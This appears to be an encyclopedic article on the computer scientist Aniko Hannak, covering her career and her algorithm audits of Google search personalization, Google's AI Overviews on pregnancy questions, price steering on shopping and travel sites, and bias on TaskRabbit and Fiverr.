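# Aniko Hannak: career and audits of online platforms

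## Career, collaborators and the idea of an algorithm audit

Anikó Hannák is a Hungarian computer scientist who studies how online platforms treat their users. She publishes as Aniko Hannak and is an associate professor of social computing at the University of Zurich, where she leads the Social Computing Group. She and her co-authors have tested search engines, online shops, travel sites and freelance marketplaces. Most of these studies are algorithm audits, which are empirical tests of deployed algorithmic systems for problematic behaviour. Auditors usually work without access to the system's code.

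Hannak explains the concern behind this work on her University of Zurich staff page, *Prof. Dr. Anikó Hannák*. Platforms record what their users do and feed this data to algorithms that pick content for each person. Because the algorithms learn from human behaviour, they can absorb human prejudice and reinforce it without anyone intending that. In her doctoral dissertation, *Personalization in Online Services*, Hannak (2016) acknowledges that personalization (showing users different content based on what the system knows or infers about them) mostly helps. Someone who searches for restaurants, for example, wants nearby ones. But she notes that users cannot see what data a company holds on them or how it changes their results, and that even the operators may not know which combination of features drives a prediction.

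### Education and posts

Hannak came to computers late. She studied applied mathematics at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest from 2005 to 2010. Her bachelor's thesis in geometry, written under Katalin Vesztergombi, covered crossing numbers (how few crossings a drawing of a network can have) and unit distances (how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart). Her CV from her time at Central European University gives these details but doesn't list sociology, although she told an interviewer for the University of Zurich's *Prof. Dr. Anikó Hannák* that she had studied "theoretical mathematics and sociology" before her doctorate.

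In 2010 she moved to Boston for a PhD in computer science at Northeastern University. In her first autumn there she was a teaching assistant for an introductory course in discrete mathematics and logic. She was new to programming and to the terminal window, the text screen where programmers type commands. People told her that anyone who knows mathematics finds programming easy, but she told the interviewer that she "had this deep fear of computers and technology" and that catching up with the doctoral classes took a lot of work. When asked which achievement she is particularly proud of, she named the degree.

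Her early projects were closer to social science than to auditing. In 2011 and 2012 she worked with Maven Seven, a Budapest firm, on a map of the Hungarian community in Boston, with the network scientist Albert-László Barabási as principal investigator. Two early papers used Twitter data. *Tweetin' in the Rain* (2012) looked for effects of weather on the mood of whole societies. *Get Back! You Don't Know Me Like That* (2014) examined when users answer a false claim by citing a fact-checking site such as Snopes, and what happens next.

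She also did two industry internships. At HP Labs in 2013, she developed methods for reading consumer opinion from tweets as they appeared. At Prezi, a presentation-software company in Budapest, she spent five months of 2015 analysing the behaviour of about 50 million users. She then wrote algorithms to improve search and recommendation on the company's site, the kinds of system she audits.

Hannak completed her dissertation in April 2016 and returned to Budapest as a postdoctoral fellow at Central European University's Center for Network Science, where she joined the Gendered Creative Teams project. In September 2018 she moved to Vienna to become an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business and a faculty member at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in the city.

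Her department announced in *Aniko Hannak becomes Assistant Professor for Social Computing* that she would join the University of Zurich on 1 November 2019 and formally take up the professorship on 1 January 2020. The Complexity Science Hub's *Aniko Hannak*, which dates her move to autumn 2019, and her faculty's *3 Questions to Anikó Hannák*, which has her joining at the beginning of January 2020, are therefore both correct. She told the faculty that one attraction of Zurich was that its computer science department belongs to the faculty of business and economics, whereas most universities put theirs in an engineering school. She became an associate professor, her present post, on 1 September 2025, according to the university's *Promotion of Prof. Anikó Hannák*.

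It is unclear whether Hannák is still affiliated with Corvinus University of Budapest. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, November 2025) lists it as her second affiliation alongside Zurich, but *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, March 2026) lists only Zurich. Outside the university, she is vice chair of a panel on global standards for AI auditing, according to *Anikó Hannák*, her profile at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE).

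### Advisers and co-authors

Alan Mislove and David Lazer advised Hannak's doctorate. Mislove is a computer scientist who measures large internet systems. He arrived at Northeastern in 2009, the same year he finished his dissertation on measuring online social networks. Lazer held a joint post in political science and computer science. In her acknowledgements, Hannak thanks Mislove for teaching her high standards "in every aspect of being a researcher" and Lazer for introducing her to interdisciplinary research.

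Hannak probably had two doctoral advisers, Mislove and Lazer. Her CV lists both, and Mislove's own CV lists "Ancsa Hannák" as a student he co-advised with Lazer from May 2010 to June 2016. The dissertation's title material names only Mislove, as does the web page *Current Students* by Christo Wilson, a Northeastern computer scientist who sat on her thesis committee. The joint account is more convincing because Mislove had no reason to share the credit if Lazer's role was nominal.

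Hannak thanks Wilson for his help with the work that became her thesis, and he co-wrote all her main audits from Northeastern: web search in 2013, online prices in 2014, the effect of location on search in 2015 and freelance marketplaces in 2017. Mislove co-wrote the same four papers, and Lazer the first three. Wilson also co-wrote the 2025 audit of Google's AI answers. His page lists its lead author, Desheng Hu, as a doctoral student at Northeastern; Hu now works in Zurich.

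Piotr Sapiezynski is second author of the 2013 search paper. He earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark under Sune Lehmann, who had co-written the weather paper with Hannak, and then worked for Mislove, as a postdoc from 2017 and as a research scientist from 2019. He and Hannak published together again in 2024, on fairness in the delivery of online advertisements, according to the University of Zurich's *Publications*. Markus Strohmaier, who took Hannak into his team as an intern, co-wrote the 2017 labour-market paper on freelance marketplaces. She ran that project between Northeastern and GESIS, a social science institute in Cologne.

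Hannak's collaborators in Zurich have been members of her own group. Aleksandra Urman co-authored the audit of AI answers and is lead author of *GoogleTrendArchive*, a public record of 7.6 million surges in Google searches across 125 countries. Hannak supervised Joachim Baumann's doctorate, which had algorithmic fairness as a main subject, according to MilaNLP's *Joachim Baumann*. He had moved to Stanford by the end of 2025. According to the University of Zurich, the group also works on remedies and policy recommendations, which go beyond the auditing Hannak learned in Boston.

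### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Social scientists developed the audit method to detect racial discrimination in housing, long before anyone applied it to software. Testers who differ in race but match in every respect that should matter try to rent or buy the same home, and the researcher compares the answers they get. Economists adapted the design to hiring by sending employers job applications that differ only in the name. *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed* (Matias, 2014) describes a version aimed at universities, in which professors received meeting requests under varying names. Requests that appeared to come from women or members of a racial minority were less likely to get a reply.

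The design is attractive because it demands little of the person under test and doesn't require knowing what a landlord is thinking. If two applicants differ in one feature and get different treatment, and this happens often enough to rule out chance, the feature probably caused the difference. The same reasoning applies to a company's ranking algorithm, which is about as closed to outsiders as a landlord's mind. Hannak says she often starts from a problem that people already know offline, such as discrimination or segregation, and looks at how a platform contributes to it.

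Two identical users who type the same query at the same moment may get different results, because the system is constantly changing and different servers may answer. An auditor who ignores these differences, called noise, will mistake them for personalization. Housing tests handle noise only by running many trials, but an auditor of software can measure it with a control account, which is identical to another account. Suppose that one result in twenty differs between two identical accounts. The auditor then makes a synthetic account that differs from its control in one feature, such as the gender in the user profile. If three results in twenty now differ, roughly two of the three are due to gender. If only one differs, the auditor has found no evidence that gender affects the results.

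An audit of this kind shows what a system does and, with good controls, which inputs matter, but not why the company built it that way. In 2014 an audience member asked Cedric Langbort, an engineer at the University of Illinois, about discrimination. He answered that an audit may never prove intent, but that its results might persuade a court to subpoena the company.

### Did Hannak create the method?

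Hannak writes on her staff page that in her PhD work she "created a methodology called Algorithmic Auditing". The Complexity Science Hub also uses "created", while the university's notice of her promotion uses "developed". This is a large claim for a method with earlier roots, so it is useful to compare her first audit with the proposal that applied the word "audit", in the social scientists' sense, to algorithms.

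*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* appeared in May 2013, with Hannak as the first of seven authors. According to her CV, the paper developed a way to measure how much a search engine personalizes results, applied it to real users' search sessions on Google, and looked for the causes by varying features such as the user's profile, browser and search history. In her dissertation abstract, she calls the procedure a methodology for investigating personalization and mentions auditing only in the last sentence, as something regulators might want to use it for. In the CV, written later, she says she wants to "reverse engineer" the algorithms.

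The proposal came a year later. Christian Sandvig, a communication researcher at the University of Michigan, put it forward with Kevin Hamilton, the computer scientist Karrie Karahalios and Langbort in *Auditing Algorithms*, a paper they presented in May 2014 at a preconference of the International Communication Association in Seattle. In July Sandvig, Karahalios and Langbort explained the idea at Harvard's Berkman Center. Sandvig began with SABRE, the airline booking network of the 1960s. American Airlines paid for it, and it appeared to favour the company's own flights. When the matter reached Congress, the airline's head, Bob Crandall, defended this preferential display as the whole competitive reason for having built the system. Sandvig and his colleagues proposed that social scientists should audit such systems as they had audited landlords, and he laid out five designs:

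- obtain the code and read it;
- ask users what they have experienced;
- scrape the platform's pages in bulk;
- insert "sock puppets", accounts that researchers control;
- organise many real users into a collaborative audit, which was the design he favoured.

Hannak and her co-authors had already used two methods on this list. Their synthetic accounts were sock puppets, and they had also collected results from real users recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They had not placed the work in the tradition of discrimination testing or compared it with other ways of studying a closed system. Sandvig, Karahalios and Langbort did both, and they also spelled out the legal risk. Their advisers had told them to avoid scraping, which might break a site's terms of service and invite prosecution under computer fraud laws. Sock puppets carried a similar danger.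 Hannak has been more relaxed about this. Gull's *The Secret Life of Algorithms* reports that when asked whether her research was illegal, she called it a complex question and said "It's against the terms of use, for sure".

The Sandvig group also ran a pilot study. Their tool, FeedVis, showed all the posts by a user's Facebook friends beside the posts that actually reached the user's feed. Of 40 participants, 62.5 per cent had not known, or had not been sure, that an algorithm was filtering the feed. The method relied on a complete list of posts, and two people in the audience saw this as a weakness. Chris Peterson remarked that "all" the posts already excluded whatever Facebook had removed as spam, and Sandvig agreed that he could not recover it. Judith Donath asked how the technique could work elsewhere, since most systems offer no complete list. The Northeastern procedure needs only a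 second, matched account and a measure of the noise, which is why Hannak could carry it from search engines to shops with few changes.

Tarleton Gillespie, another participant in the discussion, doubted that "audit" was the right metaphor for a collaborative study, because the classic social science audit looks more like the sock puppet design. If he is right, Hannak's synthetic accounts are closer to the housing tests than the approach Sandvig preferred is, which strengthens her claim somewhat. But others were running comparable tests at about the same time. Hannak cites Latanya Sweeney's study of Google ads, which found that searches for names associated with Black Americans were significantly more likely to bring up text suggesting an arrest record, whether or not a record existed.

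It is therefore too strong to say that Hannak "created" the algorithm audit. The idea of the audit came from housing researchers, and Sandvig's group argued for extending it to algorithms in general. Hannak can fairly claim to have led the team that built one of the first reusable procedures for auditing personalization, which centred on controlling for noise. She shares credit for that procedure with six co-authors, two of them her advisers.

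Hannak and Sandvig still seem to disagree about the value of disclosing algorithms. Hannak told Gull in 2020 that laws should make companies disclose them so that independent parties can examine them. Sandvig had doubted that reading code would help much, because code is long, changes all the time and can't be used to predict results without the company's data. Hannak's own dissertation supports him, since an operator who cannot tell which features drive a prediction has no explanation to disclose, and an independent examiner who had the code would still have to run the tests.

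## Audits of search engines, from personalized results to AI answers

Hannak started with search engines because people expect them to be neutral. In her dissertation, she writes that users want a music service to learn their taste, but that people who look up a fact rarely doubt that others see the same answer. Eli Pariser had challenged that assumption in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. A filter bubble forms when personalization hides results that an algorithm predicts a user won't want. He reported that during the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests while others got travel agencies. Pariser had examples, but hardly anyone had measured how common such differences were.

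### Separating personalization from noise

Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues tried to measure this in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013). Their basic idea was to run the same Google search from several accounts and compare the pages. Noise on Google comes not only from a changing index and different servers but also from A/B tests, in which random groups of users see altered pages. To keep it down and measure what remained, the team took four precautions:

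1. Every account sent the same query at the same moment.
2. All queries went to one fixed Google server address, from neighbouring IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections and roughly reveal their location).
3. Each account waited 11 minutes before its next query.
4. Every experiment included a control account.

The wait was necessary because one search can affect the next. When the team searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google added results about the chain in Hawaii. In another test, searching for "touring" straight after "test" brought up pages about Turing tests, so on average only seven of the ten results matched those from a search for "touring" alone. The effect disappeared after ten minutes.

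To find out how much personalization real people saw, the team paid 200 Americans with Google accounts $2 each through Mechanical Turk. Each participant's browser ran 80 searches through the team's proxy, a server that relays traffic. Whenever a search came through, the proxy made two nearly empty Google accounts run it as well. These two accounts were the controls, so the team could subtract the noise:

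*personalization = (difference between user and control) − (difference between the two controls)*

Hannak explains that this subtraction can measure how often personalization occurs overall, but can't determine whether any particular changed link is due to personalization or noise.

The team then used synthetic accounts to look for causes. The gender test, for example, used one male account, one "other" account and two female accounts, the second as a control. Each account ran 120 queries a day for a week, drawn from Google's list of popular searches for 2011 and from the health site WebMD. Further tests varied age, browser, operating system, location and whether the user had logged in.

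To test the effect of a user's search and browsing history, the researchers used twenty accounts that each imitated a demographic group, such as people earning over $150,000. Every day, before running the 120 standard queries, each account searched for websites popular with its group. In separate experiments, the accounts also clicked on the matching results or browsed the sites directly.

### Two measures of difference

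The Jaccard index measures how much two pages of results overlap by dividing the number of links they share by the number of distinct links across both pages. If two pages of ten results share eight links, each also has two that the other lacks. That makes 12 distinct links, so the index is 8/12, or 0.67. The index ranges from 0 for pages with no links in common to 1 for pages with the same set of links.

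The Jaccard index ignores order, so a page with the same ten links in reverse would still score 1. The team therefore also calculated the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring items that turns one list into the other. Deleting a and swapping b and c turns [a, b, c] into [c, b], so the distance between those lists is 2. New links also raise the edit distance, so only a high edit distance together with a high Jaccard index points to reordering.

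### What the search engines personalized

Google results for real users differed from a control's results 11.7 percentage points more often than the two controls' results differed from each other. In an extended version of the paper under the same title, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) added 100 Bing users and found a difference of 15.8 points. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to personalize, showed no noticeable personalization. All these measurements date from late 2012 and early 2013.

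Personalization varied greatly by query. On Google, company names such as "gap" and "home depot" were among the most personalized searches, along with "greece" and "human rights", while "what is gout" was among the least. Results at the top of the page changed less than those lower down. In the synthetic tests that revealed personalization, the first Google result changed 5% of the time and the seventh 33%.

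Only being logged in and the IP address had a measurable effect. On Google, logging in left the set of links unchanged but moved about two of them. Location changed both the links and their order, with an average Jaccard index of 0.91 and an edit distance of 2.12. Hannak and colleagues interpreted the 0.91 as a difference of about one result per page. That estimate seems slightly too high for pages of exactly ten results, since replacing one link gives 9/11, or 0.82. The average would be 0.91 if half the pages had one replaced link and the other half had none.

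Gender, age, browser and operating system made no measurable difference, nor did any of the simulated histories. In the extended study, Hannák and colleagues ran the tests for 30 days and added a much less subtle one. Ten accounts on each search engine ran 24 news searches a day and clicked only on links to one assigned news site, such as Fox News. After a month, neither Google nor Bing ranked the assigned site any higher.

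### Did this disprove the filter bubble?

These results count against the strongest version of Pariser's claim. If Google had been separating people by income, age or reading habits, accounts that imitated those groups should have received different pages. The boxes of news stories in the results were also nearly the same for every account, even when other links on the page differed.

But the results from the two halves of the study are hard to reconcile. In the experiment with real users, every account was logged in and every search passed through the same proxy, so neither the login nor the current IP address can explain the 11.7 points. Google must have had some information about the real accounts that it lacked about the controls. Part of it was evidently location, because Google showed many participants shops in places far from the proxy. Longer histories may have mattered too, since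 a week or a month of scripted activity on a synthetic account is a poor substitute for years of real use. Google had said in 2011 that it used people's search history. The researchers suggest that this influence might last only a few minutes, as in the "hawaii" example, but they say that their method can detect personalization, not rule it out.

A smaller problem with the 11.7 figure is that the controls used encrypted searches and the real users did not. Google refused encrypted searches through the users' proxy and switched off some personalization on unencrypted ones, so the researchers call their figure a lower bound. However, in a pilot test by Hannák and colleagues, the results of encrypted and unencrypted searches had an average Jaccard index of 0.95, compared with 0.998 for two encrypted searches. A little of the measured difference may therefore be due to the connection and not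 the user, and the true figure could lie on either side of 11.7.

The team also compared links rather than page content, even though two different links may carry the same news and one missing link may matter a lot. A later Northeastern project addressed the political concern more directly by scoring websites by the party leanings of the Twitter users who shared them. In its summary on *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*, the university's Algorithm Auditing Research Group reports no evidence that personalization creates filter bubbles on Google Search, although partisanship varied with the query and the position on the page. The filter bubble on Google was therefore probably much weaker than Pariser feared, at least in the years these studies cover.

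The same may not be true today. Mehta (2026) reports in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* that Google promoted "hyperpersonalized" search responses at its 2026 developer conference.

### Location at close range

Location had been the strongest single influence in 2013. Because neighbourhoods differ in race, income and politics, a search engine that personalizes by place might end up personalizing by those as well. Chloe Kliman-Silver, then at Brown University, led a follow-up study, *Location, Location, Location* (2015), with Hannak and three of the earlier authors. They used the mobile version of Google, which asks the browser for its coordinates, and had their script supply false ones. To check that this worked, they sent the same coordinates from 50 machines across the United States, and 94% of the results were identical.

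The team chose 59 points: the centres of 22 states, 22 Ohio counties and 15 voting districts in Cuyahoga County, Ohio. The paper also gives totals of 66 and 75, but only 59 matches this breakdown. The districts were about a mile apart and the counties about 100 miles apart. Over 30 days the team ran 240 queries, including 33 for local places such as "bank" or "KFC", 87 on controversial topics and 120 for politicians' names. They ran each search twice at the same moment to measure noise.

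Only the local queries produced large differences. After the team subtracted noise, 18–34% of the results for these queries depended on location, and six to ten links appeared in a different order. The differences grew with distance, most sharply between the district and county comparisons. Most of the changes affected ordinary links, while Google's map boxes accounted for about a quarter or less. Results for generic words such as "school" varied more than those for brand names.

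For politicians and controversial topics, the differences were so close to the noise that the team could hardly attribute them to location. The main exceptions among the politicians were those with common names, such as "Bill Johnson", for whom the searches probably returned results about different people.

Some voting districts received similar results, so the team compared them on 25 demographic features, including poverty, education and ethnic composition. None explained the pattern. This is mildly reassuring, but fifteen districts in one county are too few to rule out a modest effect.

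The study also found that two identical local searches, made from the same place at the same time, often returned substantially different results. This was puzzling because Google had the exact coordinates and should have easily found the nearest school.

### AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby care

By 2025 many Google searches produced a direct answer above the list of links. These answers included AI Overviews, which a language model writes, usually from several web pages, and Featured Snippets, which are passages Google extracts from a single page. Desheng Hu led an audit of the quality of these answers, which was posted in November 2025 and published at ICWSM 2026, a conference on the web and social media. Hu and colleagues chose pregnancy and baby care because mistakes there can be serious and many people don't check what they read. In a survey they cite, 85% of pregnant women had looked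 for pregnancy information on Google, but only 42% had checked online information with their doctors.

The team started from a public collection of 10.4 million Bing queries and used keywords and a language model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow it to 9,516 relevant ones. From these they drew 1,037 questions of six types, such as "when" and "how to". They added 157 yes-or-no questions in three wordings each: neutral ("Can infants have juice?"), positive ("Is it safe…?") and negative ("Is it unsafe…?"). The total was 1,508 queries.

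On 8 and 9 April 2025, an automated browser ran all the queries from New York without logging in. This held the user constant, so the audit can't show whether two people get different AI Overviews. An earlier check with 528 queries in five American cities had found no significant differences by location, which fits the 2015 finding that results for general questions depend little on location.

Three human coders then assessed whether paired answers agreed, and two coded the other qualities of the text. On a trial sample, the three coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, which is decent for such a fuzzy judgement (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

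| | AI Overviews | Featured Snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared (of 1,508 queries) | 84% | 32.5% |
| Highly relevant to the question | 96.6% | 88.7% |
| Contained a medical safeguard | 11% | 7% |
| Links to health and wellness sites | 66% | 67% |
| Low-credibility sources, among the most-cited sites | 17% | 9% |

Google's ordinary links did worse on both measures of sources. Only 50% led to health sites, and 35% of the links to the most-cited sites had low credibility. However, Featured Snippets drew on business and shopping sites more often than the ordinary links did.

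An AI Overview and a Featured Snippet both appeared for 322 queries, and 32.3% of these pairs were inconsistent. The figure rose to 40.7% when the coders compared only the highlighted text, which is all a hurried reader may see. Of the full pairs, 1.8% (about six) directly contradicted each other, 18.7% had mismatched numbers, and 11.8% differed in conditions, severity or focus. In one numerical mismatch, baby acne would clear up in "a few weeks or months" according to one answer, but in days to a couple of weeks according to the other. On whether pregnant women can eat ice cream, the AI Overview specified pasteurized milk and no raw eggs, while the Featured Snippet treated ice cream as an ordinary sugary treat.

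The coders compared the answers with each other and not with a medical standard, so a disagreement shows a problem for readers but doesn't show which answer is wrong. The AI Overview warned that feta was dangerous in pregnancy, while the Featured Snippet listed it as safe. The AI Overview called lunch meat generally safe and recommended heating it, while the Featured Snippet said it wasn't safe. Sometimes both answers may be right under different conditions. For example, feta made from unpasteurized milk carries a risk of listeria, a bacterial infection that can cause miscarriage. Two answers that agree may also both be wrong. The audit therefore doesn't show that a third of AI Overviews are false.

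The figures for safeguards, meaning advice to consult a health professional, whether described as essential or merely suggested, also need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues call the low rates concerning, but acknowledge that no accepted standard says which questions need such advice. A question about taking a medicine in pregnancy probably does, but one about when babies start eating cereal may not. The AI Overviews insisted on a consultation for 13–21% of the reworded questions, many of which ask directly about safety, compared with 0–9% across the six general question types. The overall 11% therefore partly reflects the mix of questions and doesn't measure how many necessary warnings were missing.

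The team also found 157 AI Overviews that were in the page's code but that Google didn't display. (The match with the number of reworded questions is a coincidence.) About 16% of these hidden answers had low relevance, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and only 31% agreed with the Featured Snippet where there was one, compared with 67%. The hidden answers often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google appears to screen answers after generating them, though the audit can't show whether it screens for poor quality or for sensitive subjects. Any screening doesn't catch everything, since Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam reported in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (September 2026) that displayed answers still lend support to some conspiracy theories.

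Earlier studies of AI search engines had found that answers tend to echo the slant of the question. The Hu audit tested this on 118 questions for which all three wordings produced an AI Overview, and found no statistically significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer (p = 0.08). This is welcome, because a parent who asks whether something is "unsafe" should get the same advice as one who asks whether it is "safe". But it is not strong evidence that no link exists, because the p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and the test treated the three wordings of a question as unrelated observations. Comparing each question with its own rewordings would probably have been more sensitive. Wording did affect which features appeared. Featured Snippets showed up for 48% of the negative questions and 25% of the neutral ones.

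### Google's response and later audits

Google doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the Hu audit, but its response to another critic suggests how it might. In July 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children. The group ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts, according to Bonggolto (2026) in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*. Google dismissed these as a "narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries", McNeal (2026) writes in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*. That objection would be weaker against Hu and colleagues, who took most of their questions from real searches, but it would still have some force because they balanced the question types artificially and wrote the positive and negative versions themselves.

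Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes a later analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited source. The analysis is probably *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit that covers the same ground. Its figure is much lower than the Hu audit's one in three, but the two don't conflict because they measure different things. The later analysis compares each claim with the page it cites. The Hu audit compares the whole answer with the Featured Snippet beside it. An AI Overview could therefore pass the later test by accurately repeating a bad source, and fail the earlier one because the Featured Snippet was wrong.

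## Audits of online prices and job markets

After studying search engines, Hannak and her co-authors turned to online shops, which can use what they know about customers to make them pay more. The travel site Orbitz had already placed more expensive hotels higher in the results for Mac users searching for some destinations, though it dropped the practice after a month. To find out how common such practices were, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, examined ten general retailers, such as Walmart and Home Depot, and six travel sites. They left out Amazon because it hosts so many separate merchants.

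The study looked for two practices. Price discrimination means showing different users different prices for the same product. Price steering means changing which products a user sees, or their order, so that more expensive or cheaper ones are more prominent, without changing any prices. Shops can steer because they usually sort results by something vague, such as "best match".

### A score for steering

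Price discrimination is easy to recognise once an auditor has two price lists for the same products. Steering is harder, because two pages can differ without either being dearer. The team therefore borrowed nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which search engineers use to score how close a ranking comes to an ideal one. Engineers normally give each result a value for relevance. The team used its price instead, which made the "ideal" page the one with the dearest products first. If *gᵢ* is the price of the item at rank *i*, then

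*DCG = g₁ + g₂/log₂2 + g₃/log₂3 + … + gₖ/log₂k*

and nDCG is the DCG of the observed page divided by the DCG of the dearest-first page.

Suppose that a site lists three hotels, cheapest first, at $100, $200 and $300. The DCG is 100 + 200/1 + 300/1.585, or about 489. With the most expensive first, it would be 300 + 200/1 + 100/1.585, or about 563. The nDCG is 489/563, or about 0.87. A higher score means that more expensive hotels are nearer the top. Because log₂2 is 1, the formula gives the first two places equal weight, so swapping only the top two hotels doesn't change the score.

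### What real shoppers saw

The team recruited 300 Americans through Mechanical Turk, 100 each for general shopping, hotels and rental cars, and paid them $1 each. Their browsers ran 20 searches per site and sent any cookies the site had already stored. As in the Google study, the team ran two control searches alongside each one. In this study, the controls sent no cookies.

Nine sites (eight in the paper's introduction) showed some personalization: four retailers and five travel sites. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but some prices differed by hundreds of dollars. In a smaller case, one participant saw a hotel at $633 that both control searches offered at $565. Wherever price differences were common enough to analyse, real users saw higher prices on average than the controls. Only Sears seemed to order products by price for real users, with cheaper ones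 nearer the top.

Between 2% and 12% of participants, depending on the site, saw most of this personalization, and many of them saw it on several sites. They probably had something in common that all these sites responded to, but the team couldn't identify it. Neither location nor browser explained the pattern, and the cookies were mostly random strings that revealed nothing about a participant's history.

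### What triggered the differences

The team then used synthetic accounts to test five possible triggers: browser, operating system, login, click history and purchase history. To create purchase histories, the researchers reserved hotel rooms and cars that required no advance payment, then cancelled them. Every night for a week, one account on each travel site booked the most expensive result and another booked the cheapest. The expensive hotel bookings averaged $329 a night and the cheap ones $108. Two other accounts clicked on the most expensive or cheapest result without booking.

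Most of the tests found no effect, including all those on rental cars. But Home Depot and the hotel searches on all six travel sites each showed an effect in at least one test.

Cheaptickets and Orbitz, which belonged to the same company, charged logged-in users less for about 5% of hotels. The average saving was $12, and the sites labelled these prices "Members Only".

On Expedia and Hotels.com, another pair with one owner, the control account and its twin never received the same results, yet the control consistently matched certain accounts with different settings. The researchers traced this to A/B tests, in which Expedia sorted visitors at random into three groups according to their cookies. An account that deleted its cookies after every search kept changing groups, landing in the first 62% of the time, the second 21% and the third 9%. Expedia steered visitors in the first two groups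 by showing them more expensive hotels near the top than it showed the third, but there was no price discrimination, since everyone got the same price for the same hotel.

Priceline reordered hotels for accounts that had clicked on or booked cheap rooms. The new order had no relation to price, so the team did not count it as steering.

Travelocity gave users of Apple's mobile browser about $15 off some hotels without labeling the discount. The paper gives the share of hotels discounted as about 5%, but also as five on a page of 50, which would be 10%.

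On most days, Home Depot showed mobile and desktop users almost entirely different products for the same search, and the mobile selection was more expensive. Android users also saw different prices on about 6% of products, though the average difference was only 41 cents. Hannak and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been a side effect of running separate mobile and desktop versions of the site. They still call it personalization because the user's device reliably determined the result.

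### Were the sites charging what each person would pay?

Perfect price discrimination means charging each customer the most they are willing to pay. None of the mechanisms above does this. Sites advertise member discounts, and any customer can qualify for them. Test groups are assigned at random, so rich and poor visitors are equally likely to see the expensive hotels. Such tests may still help a company learn how to earn more from everyone. Wilson suggested to Science News that they help a site learn whether showing people expensive hotels first leads them to book more expensive ones.

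Travelocity's discount comes closer to pricing by what customers will pay, because the phone a person uses may be related to how much they will spend, but the discount made hotels cheaper for Apple users. Priceline had the most suitable data, a record of what people had chosen and at what price, but did not use it to steer them toward more expensive rooms.

The sites may still have raised prices for some shoppers based on an estimate of what they would pay. The synthetic tests mostly uncovered discounts, while the real shoppers saw higher prices than the controls, so something the team did not test probably raised their prices.

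The researchers sent a draft to the six companies they had identified and heard back from two. Orbitz confirmed its member prices but objected to the description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", and the researchers removed the term. Expedia confirmed the A/B tests but denied varying the price of rental cars. According to the project page at Northeastern University, the researchers rechecked their data and again found that real users saw altered car prices significantly more often than the controls.

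Wilson points out in Northeastern Global News' *Study* that coupons and student discounts are price discrimination too, and that the problem arises when customers can't see it. He declined to give tips for finding the best price because sites regularly change their algorithms. The results cover these 16 sites in the spring of 2014.

### Freelancers on TaskRabbit and Fiverr

In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) studied two sites that rank workers: TaskRabbit, where customers hire people for household jobs such as cleaning, and Fiverr, which offers online services such as logo design. The university's own article in Northeastern Global News, *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces*, describes Wilson as leading the research, but Hannak is the paper's first author.

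In late 2015 the team collected the profiles of all 3,707 TaskRabbit workers in the 30 cities the site covered, and of 9,788 Fiverr workers from nine job categories. Neither site listed gender or race, so two Mechanical Turk workers labelled each profile photo as male or female and as White, Black or Asian, and the researchers settled disagreements. The labels reflect how a worker looks to strangers and may be wrong about the person, but customers choosing from photos form the same kind of impression. This method left 12% of TaskRabbit workers and 56% of Fiverr workers unlabelled, many of those on Fiverr because they had no photo or used a picture of something else.

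The team then used regressions to compare workers who were similar in other respects. On TaskRabbit, the regression for the number of reviews controlled for completed tasks, "Elite" status, length of membership, recent activity and average rating. On Fiverr, the controls included response time, the length of the worker's self-description and linked social media accounts. For reviews, the team used a negative binomial regression, a model for counts whose coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. For example, the coefficient for White women on TaskRabbit was −0.105, which means they received 10% fewer reviews than comparable White men (e^−0.105 is 0.90).

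| | TaskRabbit | Fiverr |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, women | White women 10% fewer than White men | No significant difference |
| Reviews, Black workers | No significant difference | 38% fewer than White workers |
| Reviews, Asian men | 13% fewer than White men | No significant difference |
| Ratings, women | No significant difference | Slightly higher (mean 3.4 against 3.3 for men) |
| Ratings, Black workers | Lower (mean 0.97 against 0.98 for White workers) | Lower (mean 3.0 against 3.3 for White workers) |

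The mean ratings are raw averages, out of 1 on TaskRabbit and out of 5 on Fiverr, and the regressions test whether differences are significant. The TaskRabbit gap is statistically significant but so small that few customers would notice it. The Fiverr averages are oddly low for a site where the median rating was 4.8. Ratings there run from 1 to 5, yet workers without a photo had a median of 0, so the team seems to have counted unrated workers as zeros. If so, part of the racial gap in ratings may reflect differences in how many workers had found a first customer.

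The paper's summary states that Asian workers on Fiverr received significantly higher ratings, but its regression, which is the better guide, shows significantly lower ones. Their raw mean rating equals that of White workers.

The team also measured how often the positive and negative words in reviews were adjectives, because calling someone "a fantastic programmer" describes a lasting trait, while praising how well they built a website describes one piece of work. They found no clear pattern on TaskRabbit. On Fiverr, negative words about Black workers were more likely to be adjectives, and positive words about Black women were less likely to be.

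### From biased customers to biased rankings

Although customers write the reviews, the platform decides who appears first. According to BloombergQuint's *Studies Show Racial and Gender Discrimination Throughout the Gig Economy*, Wilson believed the companies had enabled people to act on their biases, though they had not built explicitly discriminatory systems.

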